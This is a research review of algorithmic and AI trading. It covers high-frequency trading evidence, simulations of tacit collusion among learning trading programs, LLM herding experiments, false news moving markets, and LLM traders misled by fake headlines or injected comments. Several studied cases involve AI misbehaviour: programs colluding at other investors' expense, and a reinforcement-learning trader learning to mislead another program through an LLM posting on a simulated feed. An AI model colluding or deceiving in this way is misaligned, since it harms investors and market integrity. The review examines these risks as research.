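There is strong evidence that algorithmic trading lowers costs in ordinary conditions, at least for large stocks. There is also good evidence that high-frequency firms behave differently when many stocks fall together, which makes automated liquidity less reliable at those times. But none of these studies compares these firms with human market makers in a similar crash, so they don't show whether markets were any safer before automation.

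### Whether the older results still hold

Most of this evidence comes from trading between 2003 and 2015, because exchanges and regulators rarely release data that identify high-frequency firms. Even the 2025 study of the Paris market uses trades from 2013.

Ibikunle and colleagues tried to get round this with machine learning. They used Nasdaq data from 2009, which showed which trades involved high-frequency firms, to train a model to recognise HFT from 24 public measures, such as the number of trades and the amount on offer. They then applied the model to later years. In one check, they used a delay that the exchange NYSE Amex deliberately added to its orders in July 2017, which made speed less valuable. In the affected stocks, the model's estimates of liquidity-demanding HFT fell by 2.8% and its estimates of liquidity-supplying HFT fell by 4.6%.

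They also trained a model on Paris data from 2009 and tested it against actual HFT there in 2010 and 2017. It did no worse in the later year, which suggests that HFT left similar traces in both. But once they controlled for lasting differences between stocks and daily market-wide changes, the model explained less than half a percent of the remaining variation in either year. It may be good at identifying which stocks attract HFT, but in Paris it was poor at detecting when HFT in a particular stock rose or fell.

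The researchers in this study use machine learning as a tool, but neither this study nor the others identify traders who use it. Some of the older findings probably apply to such traders anyway. A market maker with a better forecasting model still loses money on out-of-date quotes and still faces larger losses when its holdings all fall together. But the model could help it recognise a temporary fall and keep buying, or predict the next wave of selling and get out sooner.

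European transaction reports already include codes that identify trading algorithms. If firms also had to state whether each algorithm used a trained model, regulators could compare how algorithms with and without trained models traded the next time many shares fell at once.

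## Theory and simulation: collusion and herding among trading programs

The market studies could not separate traders that use machine learning from the rest, and few firms let AI agents trade at all. Researchers have therefore built artificial markets and let learning programs trade in them. Much of this work concerns two ways programs could harm a market even if each does its own job well. In tacit collusion, the programs compete less than they could, without any agreement or communication, and earn more at other investors' expense. In herding, many of them make the same trade at the same time.

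### A market in which restraint pays

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which only a few speculators know what an asset is worth. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, describes it as a generalised, endlessly repeated version of Albert Kyle's 1985 model. In each round the speculators choose how much to buy or sell. Noise traders send random orders, and "information-insensitive" investors respond to the price without knowing the value. A market maker sets the price without being able to tell informed orders from random ones.

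The speculators profit from the gap between price and value, but their own orders narrow it. Suppose two programs correctly value a share at £112 while everyone else values it at £100, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price for both by £1. If each buys 4,000 shares, the price reaches £108 and each earns £16,000. Neither could earn more by changing only its own order, so this is the competitive result.

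If each program buys only 3,000 shares, the price stops at £106 and each earns £18,000. The investors who sold to them receive £2 a share less, and the price reflects half of the news instead of two-thirds. But if one program buys 4,500 shares while the other buys 3,000, it earns £20,250 and its rival only £13,500. Both will therefore keep to 3,000 shares only if something makes buying more unprofitable, or if they never learn that buying more is profitable.

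### How the programs learn

The speculators in the simulation use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table of scores, one for every order it could send in every state of the market. The state is what the program observes, such as the asset's value and the last price. After each round, the program updates the score of the order it has just sent:

new *Q*(state, order) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(state, order) + *α* × [profit + *ρ* × best *Q*(next state)]

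*Q* is the program's estimate of what an order will earn, now and later. The learning rate *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how far a single result moves that estimate. Profit is what the order earned in this round. The discount factor *ρ*, also between 0 and 1, sets how much a pound in the next round counts compared with a pound now. "Best *Q*(next state)" is the highest *Q* in the table for any order in the next state. The program usually sends the order with the highest *Q*, but sometimes tries one at random to gather experience.

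In slides presented in 2025, Dou and colleagues describe the goal of this process as finding the order that maximises expected profit now plus *ρ* times the expected value of the next state. The programs start with no theory of the market and no instruction to cooperate.

### Punishment and timidity

Programs can learn to punish a rival that trades aggressively. Each trades modestly while the price stays near the level that mutual restraint would produce, and trades heavily after the price moves further than that. In the example, suppose one large order leads both programs to buy 4,000 shares in every later round. A program that places the large order gains £2,250 once and then loses £2,000 a round, so restraint is more profitable as long as *ρ* is above about 0.53. Q-learning can learn this strategy by trial and error, because large orders are repeatedly followed by states with low profits.

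This works only if a program can infer from the price what its rival did. If random orders move the price a lot, the program can't distinguish an aggressive rival from noise. Dou and colleagues find this "price-trigger" behaviour where noise is low and information-insensitive investors are very common. When those investors dominate, prices absorb less of the speculators' information, which leaves the speculators more profit to protect.

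In other conditions, the programs still earn more than competition would allow, but the cause is a flaw in learning that the researchers call over-pruning. If we ignore future rounds, the program that buys 4,500 shares has a score of £20,250 for that order and £18,000 for an order of 3,000. If noise traders happen to push the price up by another £6, the large order loses £6,750. With *α* at 0.1, its new score is 0.9 × £20,250 − 0.1 × £6,750, or £17,550. The small order now has the higher score, so the program may rarely try the large one again, and the effect of one unlucky loss may never be corrected.

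Good luck has the opposite effect only briefly. If noise lowers the price by £6, the score of the large order rises too high, but the program keeps sending that order and ordinary results bring the score back down. The same adverse price shock also causes a bigger loss on a large order, because it applies to more shares. As a result, the programs all trade too cautiously, although none of them is reacting to the others.

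The Bank of England speech *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) summarises an earlier version of this research. In some environments the programs' profits came close to those of a full cartel, while prices became less informative and the market less liquid.

### Objections to the collusion result

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement, and the researchers say there was no agreement, communication or intent. Economists call such cases "tacit collusion", and the investor who receives £106 instead of £108 loses £2 whatever it is called. The objection is stronger against over-pruning, where no program's behaviour depends on what a rival did. It also matters legally, because courts often look for an agreement.

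The restraint caused by over-pruning may also be fragile, because competition between programmers could remove it. A firm with a better learning method would discover that larger orders are more profitable, and would take profit from its more cautious rivals without facing punishment. This is less likely if most firms use similar methods with the same flaw, which Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, calls "homogenized learning biases".

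Training time is a more practical difficulty. Suppose a program's table covers 30 past prices, 10 asset values and 15 order sizes, which makes 4,500 scores. With *α* at 0.01, it takes about 460 updates to reduce the influence of a starting score to 1%, so the whole table needs about 2 million rounds even if the program updates every score equally often. At one round per second, that takes 68 trading days of eight and a half hours. At one round per trading day, it takes more than 8,000 years. During that time the market would change and the rivals would also be learning.

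A firm could shorten the time its program spends learning in the market by training it in a simulator first. If the program learned to punish simulated rivals, the same strategy might not work against real ones, which may respond differently to the same price. Excessive caution could transfer more easily, because a program that has wrongly learned to avoid large orders will keep avoiding them whoever its rivals are.

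The small number of speculators also favours collusion. With ten programs in the example instead of two, perfect restraint would earn each £3,600, and any one could make £10,890 by abandoning it. Each program's order would also be a smaller part of the total and harder to detect from the price. Real markets have many traders, but some activities are concentrated. In the London data from 2015, six firms won 82% of the speed races. The simulation is therefore more relevant to a market with a few dominant fast firms than to the stock market as a whole.

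### How correlation adds up

Herding requires no punishment and no long training. It can happen in a single round if enough orders point the same way.

Suppose *N* traders each send one order, positive for a purchase and negative for a sale. Every order has variance *s*², and any two orders have correlation *r*. The variance of the total is the sum of *N* variances of *s*² and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of *r* *s*²:

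variance of total orders = *N* *s*² (1 + (*N* − 1) *r*)

With 100 traders and *s* = 1, the standard deviation of the total is 10 if *r* = 0, because most purchases and sales cancel out. If *r* = 0.3, the variance is 100 × (1 + 99 × 0.3) = 3,070 and the standard deviation is about 55. Even a correlation of 0.05, which would be hard to notice between any two traders, raises the standard deviation to about 24.

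*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) applies the same relationship to the average order. Dividing the total by *N* gives a variance of (1 − *r*)*s*²/*N* + *r* *s*². As more traders join, the first term shrinks towards zero but *r* *s*² stays the same. With *r* = 0.3, going from 100 traders to 1,000 lowers the standard deviation of the average order only from 0.554 to 0.548.

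The formula holds whatever causes the correlation, whether traders copy one another or react alike to the same news without seeing each other's trades. A high *r* isn't always harmful. If a share is underpriced and 100 programs all buy it, they correct the price sooner.

### Language models in a herding experiment

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), the Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee tested whether LLMs copy other traders. They repeated a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino in which 32 finance professionals in London traded an imaginary asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, which is right 70% of the time. Traders act one after another and can see the earlier trades, and the price adjusts after each trade.

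In every round, the traders state what they would do after a white signal and after a blue one. A trader who would buy after either signal is ignoring private information. Hansen and Lee count this as herding if most earlier trades were also purchases, and as contrarian trading if most were sales.

In one version, the price fully reflects each trade, so traders always do best by following their own signals. In another, the market maker is unsure whether there is any news and adjusts the price slowly. After several purchases, the price may still be too low, so buying can be profitable even after a bad signal. The table compares the professionals with the average of four LLMs.

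| Decision | People, full price adjustment | LLMs, full price adjustment | People, slow price adjustment | LLMs, slow price adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed either signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Followed one signal, did not trade on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Made the same trade after either signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Did not trade after either signal | 12% | 0.1% | 17% | 0% |
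| Did the opposite of both signals | 3% | 0% | Under 1% | 0% |

The LLMs never herded in this test. When they made the same trade whichever signal they received, they always traded against the crowd. Hansen and Lee see this as an early sign that AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles.

The LLMs' explanations make the result less reassuring. In nearly two-thirds of them, the model calculated the asset's value from its own signal alone, which gives 70 after good news and 30 after bad. In one session, after a run of sales had driven the price down to 15.52, a model with a bad signal bought because 30 is more than 15.52. Its calculation left out the sales, which were evidence that the asset was worthless. The LLMs avoided herding partly because they didn't use the information in other traders' decisions. When prices adjusted slowly, herding would have been the best choice in 37% of decisions,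 but the LLMs never chose it.

An investment firm would probably try to correct such a costly mistake. When Hansen and Lee told the models when herding was optimal, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the slow version, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Tuning an LLM for profit could therefore bring back much of the herding that the untuned model avoided.

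The labels on the signals also mattered. When red meant good news and green meant bad, the models did the opposite of both signals in about a quarter of decisions. This was because Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much as before. All four models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

### Shared information in a simulated market

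Each trader in the Federal Reserve experiment had a private signal, but in a real market many programs read the same news. Ross and colleagues studied that case by first measuring how similar different LLMs' trades are, then putting copies of one model in a simulated market.

For the first step, they gave seven LLMs the same 64 scenarios, which varied in how far the price was from the asset's true value, recent price trends, volatility and analysts' views. They removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between price and value, and compared what was left. Pairs of models that scored higher on general benchmarks were more similar in their remaining behaviour. Having the same developer had no significant effect on similarity.

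The correlated part accounted for about half of a single model's remaining variance, which implies an average correlation near 0.5. If that applied to 100 traders with *s* = 1, the standard deviation of their total orders would be about 70. But the researchers averaged five answers from each model, which removes some random variation and makes the models look more alike than single orders would. The link with capability also rests on only 21 pairs of the same seven models, and at most four of those pairs can have shared a maker. It is too early to conclude that using LLMs from several companies would do little to reduce herding.

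In the simulated market, copies of one LLM traded a single asset alongside noise traders for 100 rounds. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and the LLMs received a noisy signal of that value. The more LLMs there were, the more closely the price followed the true value. With only LLMs trading, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The errors differed because some models traded more heavily than others when the price was wrong, and Sonnet, the most capable on the benchmarks, traded the most cautiously.

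Ross and colleagues then added eight comments to every LLM's input in every round, all claiming that the value signal was 25% to 30% too high. An LLM that accepted this would treat an asset worth 120 as worth about 92 to 96 and sell it at 100. With only LLMs in the market, the average error rose to between five and seven times its level with noise traders alone. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders moved the price towards the true value, compared with 68% for a Gemini model and 54% for Haiku. With mixed, neutral comments, all three models traded in the right direction every time.

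This was an extreme test. Every comment gave the LLMs the same instruction throughout, to trade on the lower value, and nobody in the market could check the comments independently. The test still shows how the same correlation can steady or distort a price, depending on whether the shared information is accurate. The researchers ran the market with only three models and measured the effect of capability separately, so the test doesn't show that a market of more capable models is less stable.

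### Why the results differ

The results of the Federal Reserve experiment and the simulated market are compatible. The experiment gave the LLMs separate information, while the simulation gave them the same information, so LLMs may be reluctant to copy other traders' orders and still react alike to the same report.

Whether LLMs herd may also depend on the form of the information. *Fin-Bias*, a study covered in the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), found that LLMs copy analysts' ratings when these appear in their input. A rating states a conclusion, whereas a trader has to infer one from a list of earlier trades. LLMs that ignore earlier trades could therefore still follow analysts, whose ratings reach many firms at once.

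The survey also describes *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, a simulation in which similar prompts led to correlated trading, and StockAgent, in which replacing the underlying model changed how the market behaved. A firm might reduce *r* among its own agents by varying their instructions, but it can't control those its competitors write.

The other traders in a market also affect the outcome. TwinMarket, with up to 1,000 simulated investors, produced bubbles as optimism spread from one to another. Ouyang and Sui (2026) built a market with only AI traders, which leaves out any person who might buy when the programs all sell. In another simulation from the survey, a reinforcement-learning trader controlled an LLM that posted on a simulated social feed. The trader raised its own profit by about 50% by learning to mislead a program that traded on sentiment, which could make bad trades even when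 its model was working properly.

### Hall's argument and the Bank of England's assessment

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), built a 2024 speech around two imaginary trading programs. One, "Val", estimates what assets are worth. If it does this better than people, investors move their money to it and human traders leave. Prices then become more accurate on ordinary days, but the market relies on fewer ways of judging value. As more money follows the same strategy, each trade earns less, so firms borrow more to keep up their returns, which makes a surprise more damaging. Hall compares this with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998.

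Hall argues that a program like "Flo", which predicts other traders' orders instead of asset values, could learn to collude, as in the simulations by Dou and colleagues. It might also learn that it makes the most money in unstable markets, and sell when prices are falling to push them down further. That tendency could appear only in a crisis.

Hall's prediction that programs will become more alike is, by his own account, an intuition. He accepts that programs with different data, settings and time horizons could be as varied as human traders. Falling returns also give firms a reason to leave a crowded strategy for another, which works against his prediction. Traders can also crowd into the same trades without AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes hedge funds using borrowed money for similar trades in government bonds, and links their selling to a rise in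 French bond yields. It is therefore more useful to compare *r* with AI agents to the *r* that people and older programs already produce.

Hall wants firms to test such programs alongside many other agents, search them for hidden tendencies to amplify shocks, and apply stop-loss limits, which close positions after a certain loss. He also warns that similar stop-loss rules can make traders sell together. A limit that protects one firm could increase herding if many firms set theirs at similar levels. Supervisors would need to compare limits across firms as well as check that each firm has one.

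Hall stressed in 2024 that these were possible future risks. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026 he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

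The *Financial Stability Report* came out two weeks later, on 26 November. Its summary states that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to align and control both single agents and groups of them. It links this difficulty mainly to cyber and operational risks, and to the financial system's dependence on shared technologies and providers. Business Quarter reports that the FPC still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, but wants safeguards to develop as agents gain authority. The committee worries that agents could speed up withdrawals of deposits and investments and leave less time to respond, even if every agent works as intended.

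The correlation *r* in the formula describes a group of traders, so a firm can't find it by testing only its own agent. A person who approves that agent's orders one by one can't see it either, because each order may look sensible to someone who doesn't see the other 99.

Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that AI agents could be hard to supervise because they can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to understand or predict the agents. This could make prices harder to interpret, and Brunnermeier recommends separating markets so that a human fallback remains. The argument is theoretical and assumes that agents' decisions cannot be expressed in human concepts.

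### Project Logos and the lack of live evidence

BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) is a collaboration between the innovation hub of the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. It will place LLM-based portfolio managers in a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules, to find out what makes their decisions more or less correlated. It will also study behaviour under stress and ways to change it. According to Breeden, this could include building public policy goals into agents' objectives, or testing market-wide limits similar to kill switches. The project was still under way in June 2026, and BIS had reported no results.

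Comparing LLMs with rule-based managers could show whether LLMs would be more or less stable than the programs that now do much of the trading. Ross and colleagues compared LLMs with noise traders, who trade at random, and Hansen and Lee compared them with people, so neither study tested this. A market maker with fixed rules may also sell when many shares fall together, as high-frequency firms did on Nasdaq.

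The simulations also leave out much of what could limit or worsen herding in practice. The market in Ross and colleagues' study has one asset and a market maker who never stops quoting prices, so it can't reproduce a crash in which losses on one share force sales of another and liquidity disappears. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025) points to weaknesses in the simulated traders, including LLMs' poor numerical reasoning and the lack of a tested way to give them realistic attitudes to risk. Newer models may calculate better, but that alone wouldn't make them behave like a fund manager who could lose clients. *Agentic Trading* (2026), another survey, therefore treats such simulations as a way to generate hypotheses.

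Economists already have measures of herding in real markets. One, by Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny, tests whether a group of investors takes the same side of a trade more often than chance would explain. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that had applied such a measure to live trading by AI agents. The value of *r* for those agents is therefore unknown, and so is whether any of them have learned to collude.

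## When trading programs act on the news

Ross and colleagues had to invent the misleading comments that their simulated traders read. Real trading programs were reading news with simpler software long before LLMs, and researchers have measured some of the effects.

### From headline to order

Suppose the Dow Jones newswire reports at 10:00:00 that Acme has completed its purchase of a rival and that a bank advised on the deal. A news-analytics company runs the article through a program that finds the companies mentioned, assigns a category such as "acquisition completed", and gives the article a score for each company.

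von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2015), in *First to “Read” the News*, describe the scores from RavenPack, a major provider. Relevance runs from 0 to 100. Acme would get 100 as the buyer, but the bank only about 20, because advising on a deal hardly changes what a bank is worth. Sentiment runs from 0 for bad news to 100 for good news, with 50 as neutral. RavenPack's clients received the scores about 0.3 seconds after the article came out.

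A trading firm then writes a rule, such as buying 2,000 shares if relevance is at least 90 and sentiment is above 65. RavenPack advised clients to ignore articles with relevance below 90, and the researchers found no price reaction to those articles. If Acme's article scores 100 for relevance and 70 for sentiment, the program creates an order, pre-trade controls check its size and price, and the order reaches the exchange before most people have read the headline.

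Nothing in this process tests whether the article is true. The scores are based on the text, so a report of an invented takeover can score as highly as a report of a real one. Pre-trade controls don't help, because an order for 2,000 shares at the market price is ordinary. The trading system in *News-based trading strategies* (2018) also relies on the information being new, so an old story that was accurate when published could mislead it if the date is wrong.

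### What automated earnings stories changed

AP introduced its automated earnings stories in stages from October 2014. This let Elizabeth Blankespoor, Ed deHaan and Christina Zhu compare companies that AP had begun to cover with automated stories and companies that it had not. Anything that affected the whole market would show up in both groups.

Foster School of Business' *I, Robot Journalist* summarises results for 2,268 companies from early 2012 to late 2015. Their median market value was $250 million, so many had received little press attention. After earnings announcements that AP covered automatically, abnormal trading volume (trading above the usual level) rose by 11% on average. The market also became deeper, so investors could trade more shares at a given price.

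Citing an earlier draft, Nieman Lab (2016) reported an increase of about 38%. Both versions show an increase, but its size evidently depends a lot on the method or the sample.

The researchers think the extra trading came mostly from small private investors. Large investors have the figures within seconds of a company's announcement, and AP's story arrives after the main price move. The stories had no effect on how quickly prices adjusted to the news. Market depth probably improved because large investors could see that the new orders came from people who were reacting to a news story and were unlikely to have private information.

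The experiment therefore shows that machine-written news can change how much people trade. It provides no evidence that fast trading programs acted on AP's stories. Those programs would have gained little by doing so, since they could read the company's own announcement first.

### What mislabelled articles reveal

The effect of machine reading is harder to measure, because a price that jumps after good news might have jumped anyway. After RavenPack launched its fast service in April 2009, the share of the two-minute price reaction to relevant articles that came in the first ten seconds rose from 28.4% to 35.7%. But trading in general was also getting faster, so the service may not explain the whole increase.

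Von Beschwitz and colleagues used RavenPack's mistakes to separate the two. The company had improved its software and recalculated the scores of old articles. The new score better reflects how relevant an article was, while the original score shows what clients' programs received at the time.

| Original label | Corrected label | Expected price reaction if programs follow the label |
|---|---|---|
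| Relevant | Relevant | Fast and lasting |
| Not relevant | Relevant | Slower, but similar in the end |
| Relevant | Not relevant | Fast, then reversed |

The main comparison is between relevant articles that RavenPack labelled as relevant and equally relevant articles that it missed. It covers 321,912 article-company pairs from April 2009 to September 2012. The researchers looked at the first five seconds, which is too short for a person to read an article and trade on it.

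When RavenPack had labelled an article correctly, the share of the two-minute price reaction in those five seconds was 1.3 percentage points higher. That is a tenth of the average share, which implies an average of about 13%. A larger share of the trading volume also came in those seconds. Spreads widened more too, which fits the idea that other traders were wary of dealing with someone who had already processed the news.

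RavenPack had calculated scores back to 2004, so the researchers could repeat the comparison for years when no client had the scores. They found no significant difference between the two groups of articles in those years, which makes it unlikely that the articles themselves caused the gap.

Articles that RavenPack had wrongly labelled relevant initially moved prices about as much as relevant ones did. The move began to reverse after about 30 seconds, and most of it was gone within two minutes. The researchers infer that programs overreacted and people then corrected them. The timing fits that explanation, but the price data don't show who made the trades. The initial overreaction is statistically significant but the reversal is not, partly because there were few mislabelled articles.

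A score's effect on prices also depended on how accurate RavenPack had recently been for that industry. A typical increase in accuracy almost doubled the effect. It makes sense for traders to rely more on a feed that has been accurate, but this means a feed with a good record can do more damage when it makes a mistake.

A later version from the Federal Reserve, von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2018), adds evidence that high-frequency traders used the scores to bet on the direction of prices. The published version, von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2020), describes the distortions from inaccurate scores as small and quickly corrected. These estimates all cover a single provider, so the total effect of machine reading was probably larger. However, the articles were mostly genuine news with the wrong label, which readers could correct by reading them, while a false report takes longer to correct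 because someone has to check the facts.

### False stories that moved prices

In September 2008, a newspaper story about United Airlines' 2002 bankruptcy reappeared online without its original date. Google News's software indexed it as new, and a summary then reached traders' terminals. Shares in the airline's parent company lost about three-quarters of their value within minutes. Nasdaq halted trading, the company denied the report, and the shares recovered most of the loss that day. A fall that fast could have come from trading programs, automatic stop orders, frightened people or all three.

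In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House that had injured President Obama. US shares lost more than $100 billion in value within minutes and recovered once the report was exposed as false, according to Gulf News' *When fake news meets oil markets*. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, put the loss at $136 billion and blame automated systems that acted on a single unverified headline. But von Beschwitz and colleagues note that some observers at the time blamed algorithms, while others argued that people did most of the trading.

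The false tariff headline of 7 April 2025 is documented in much more detail. At about 8:30 a.m. in New York, a Fox News host asked Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, about a possible 90-day tariff pause. Hassett replied that the president would decide. *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied* (Czopek, 2025) traces what followed.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
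| 10:09 | Share prices start to climb |
| 10:11 | A small account on X posts that Trump is considering a pause for every country except China |
| 10:13 | "Walter Bloomberg", an account with 850,000 followers and no link to Bloomberg News, repeats it |
| About 10:14 | CNBC presenters mention the claim on air, and a caption soon repeats it |
| Soon after | Reuters publishes the claim, citing CNBC |
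| 10:33 | CNBC reports that the White House calls the claim "fake news" |

The S&P 500 index of large American companies gained $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, then lost $2.5 trillion by 10:41, according to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Mint. The Irish news site The Journal puts the rise at nearly 6%. The index closed only 0.2% lower. Two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries, so a trader who bought on the false headline and held might still have made money.

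Prices began to rise before the first known public post. The small account later said it had repeated a headline that trading desks were already passing around. The owner of the Walter Bloomberg account told The Wall Street Journal that they judged the headline credible partly because the market was moving, so the price rise caused by the rumour helped to spread it.

People were involved at several points. Traders cheered on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, according to Michigan Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025), and presenters discussed the claim live. *The false tariff headline that sent stocks on a $2 trillion ride* (Pitcher and Simonetti, 2025) points to high-frequency strategies that react to headlines within seconds. Such programs very probably took part, because they make up so much of the market, but the timing and size of the move don't show how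 much of the buying they did.

The episode also shows a weakness in requiring two sources before trading. CNBC and Reuters are both established news organisations, but Reuters had taken the claim from CNBC, so a program that counted outlets would have found two sources for one unverified rumour.

### AI-generated fakes

Cases with AI-generated material have had smaller effects or no measured effect. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread shortly after the US market opened. The S&P 500 briefly fell 0.3%, while gold and government bonds rose, according to Jamaica Observer's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly sends jitters through stock market*. The local fire department corrected the report. Many people suspected that AI had made the picture, but its origin remained unclear, according to The Standard's *Bogus photo of explosion at Pentagon jolts stocks*.

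In August 2026, a Chinese regulator punished an investor for using AI to write false articles about a producer of soda ash, a chemical used in glassmaking. 金融界's *警惕AI金融“小作文”！“95后”投资者造谣套利遭重罚* (2026) reports that the investor published 17 articles over two days in November 2023, claiming first a boiler failure and then earthquake damage. The articles had about 8,800 views by the day after publication. The investor made 85,000 yuan trading soda ash futures during the same period. The regulator confiscated the profit and fined the investor 400,000 yuan.

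The profit doesn't prove that the articles moved the price, because the futures might have moved anyway. The clearest evidence that the articles influenced anyone is that investors asked the company whether the claims were true. AI mainly made it cheap to publish many similar articles.

In a similar British case from November 2026, a shareholder admitted faking a £154 million takeover bid for the oil company Touchstone Exploration with guidance from ChatGPT. The shareholder hoped to double the value of shares worth nearly £70,000 (Tech Times UK's *Man Used ChatGPT to Fake £154 Million Oil Company Takeover* (2026)). That hoped-for gain doesn't show whether the share price rose or whether any trading program bought shares.

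False news can move markets even when AI played no part in writing it. In March 2026, a mistaken post on X about the US Navy in the Strait of Hormuz moved oil prices until someone corrected it, according to The Market Online. The largest moves, in 2013 and 2025, came from one or two sentences that anyone could have typed. Those sentences spread because they appeared on trusted accounts and concerned something that affected the whole market.

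### Paying for faster access

A trading firm can avoid some rumours by reading the original source. On 1 August 2026, Trump Media & Technology Group began selling fast access to posts on its social network, Truth Social, for up to $100,000 a month (Michigan Public's *For sale* (2026)). The service, Truth API, covers the ten most influential accounts. In a statement quoted by Techdirt, the company named algorithmic trading firms as intended customers.

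Customers' programs receive the posts in machine-readable form and can act on them before most investors get an alert on their phones. The advantage lasts only fractions of a second, according to Axios' *Wall Street finds new edge behind Trump's presidential paywall* (2026), but the president's posts can move the whole market. In October 2025, a threat of new tariffs on China sent the S&P 500 down 2.7%.

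Sunil (2026) reports in *Trump Media says Wall Street are paying up to $100K* that more than ten customers had signed up by 11 August. Joe Saluzzi of the brokerage Themis Trading said about 100 high-frequency trading firms might be willing to pay (Fortune, 2026). At the top price, 100 firms would bring in $10 million a month.

In July, Representative Ritchie Torres asked the US securities regulator, the SEC, to investigate, arguing that a company partly owned by a sitting president should not sell faster access to policy announcements. A company spokesperson replied that the service only delivers "publicly available" data and that critics had invented a new theory of insider trading (Fortune (2026)). In early August, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to ban the practice.

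If a post appears on the website and in the paid feed at the same moment, the feed's customers are paying for speed, as they do when they put their servers inside an exchange's data centre. If the feed gets the post first, they are paying for information nobody else has, even if only for an instant.

The feed bypasses the accounts and broadcasters that distorted Hassett's answer, but it also removes the oversight of any editor who might have questioned a suspicious post. If hackers took over one of the ten accounts and posted false news, as they did with AP's account in 2013, trading programs would receive the post before almost anyone could question it.

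### False headlines and language-model traders

Unlike a sentiment score, an LLM can reason about whether a report is plausible, but tests suggest that it often fails to. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes experiments in which altered headlines lowered LLM traders' returns and invented news changed some of their trades. In one experiment, most of the false items reached the trader's decision, but only about a quarter changed the trade.

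Wang and Saxena gave three LLMs a shareholding and a single unsourced report of bad news about the company. All three usually sold everything. The researchers also tested the models on hoaxes that had moved real markets. After two of these hoaxes, one model mostly held its shares, often explaining that the report needed confirmation, while the other two usually sold. Another model seemed to recognise one famous hoax from its training data, but sold when the researchers changed a name in the text. It had apparently remembered the hoax rather than judged whether the report was credible, so it might not catch a new hoax.

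The researchers then put hundreds of traders that behaved like these models into a simulated market. A single false headline could cause a crash, because the traders all sold their entire holdings within a few minutes. Crashes were much rarer when the traders made decisions at widely different intervals, although more traders could still cause one. The simulated market was about as thin as the market for a rarely traded share, and it took many more traders to crash a deeper one.

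Simple rules outside the model worked well. The crashes stopped when one automatic control froze new orders after a sharp fall and another stopped any trader that had lost too much. Selling automatically at a loss limit made matters far worse, which supports Hall's warning about stop-loss rules. Requiring a second source also worked, but only if that source was independent.

Wang and Saxena tested one published LLM trading system that took more than four minutes to reach a decision. That delay leaves time for a correction if the false report is a mislabelled article, because the effect of such an article mostly fades within two minutes. In April 2025, however, more than 20 minutes passed between the first post of a false headline and the White House's denial, so such a system could have bought on the headline several times.

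### Has anyone observed the full loop?

Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) raised the possibility of algorithms trading on news written by other algorithms. Researchers have observed parts of this process, but none of the studies or episodes described here traces a machine-written story through a news feed to a trading program's order.

The two natural experiments can't be combined to fill the gap. The RavenPack sample ends in September 2012, two years before AP started its automated earnings stories. The AP study found that those stories mostly influenced people, while the RavenPack study measured how programs responded to the Dow Jones newswire without separating articles written by people from those written by software. In April 2025, prices and news reinforced each other, but people relayed the headline at several of the known steps.

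The full loop is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one. About 9% of the articles in the American newspaper audit showed signs of AI, and a program that collects news from many websites will almost certainly read some articles like these, but it is less certain that it trades on them. For company earnings, a fast program does better to read the original announcement. The loop is more likely where no official source exists, as with rumours about a factory or a takeover, and where an LLM trader searches the open web.

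To observe directly how trading programs act on the news, a regulator would need to match the time and origin of each news item with the orders that followed. The codes in European transaction reports would help trace the orders, but news items carry no such codes. Trading firms would also have to record which items their programs had processed.

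## Investigations of trading failures: what the supervisors saw and did

After a serious trading failure, regulators can demand order records, system logs and internal emails that outside researchers never see. Their reports are the best evidence of what people knew while a program was going wrong and how long they took to stop it. Regulators have documented three failures well enough to follow them almost minute by minute: the flash crash of 6 May 2010, Knight Capital's losses on 1 August 2012 and Citigroup's mistaken sale on 2 May 2022. In each case, the program at the centre of the investigation only carried out orders that people had already decided on, so even programs with little discretion can do a lot of damage.

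### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Staff at the CFTC, the US futures regulator, prepared the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, with the SEC and released the findings on 30 September 2010. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the main findings and adds its own analysis of the trading records.

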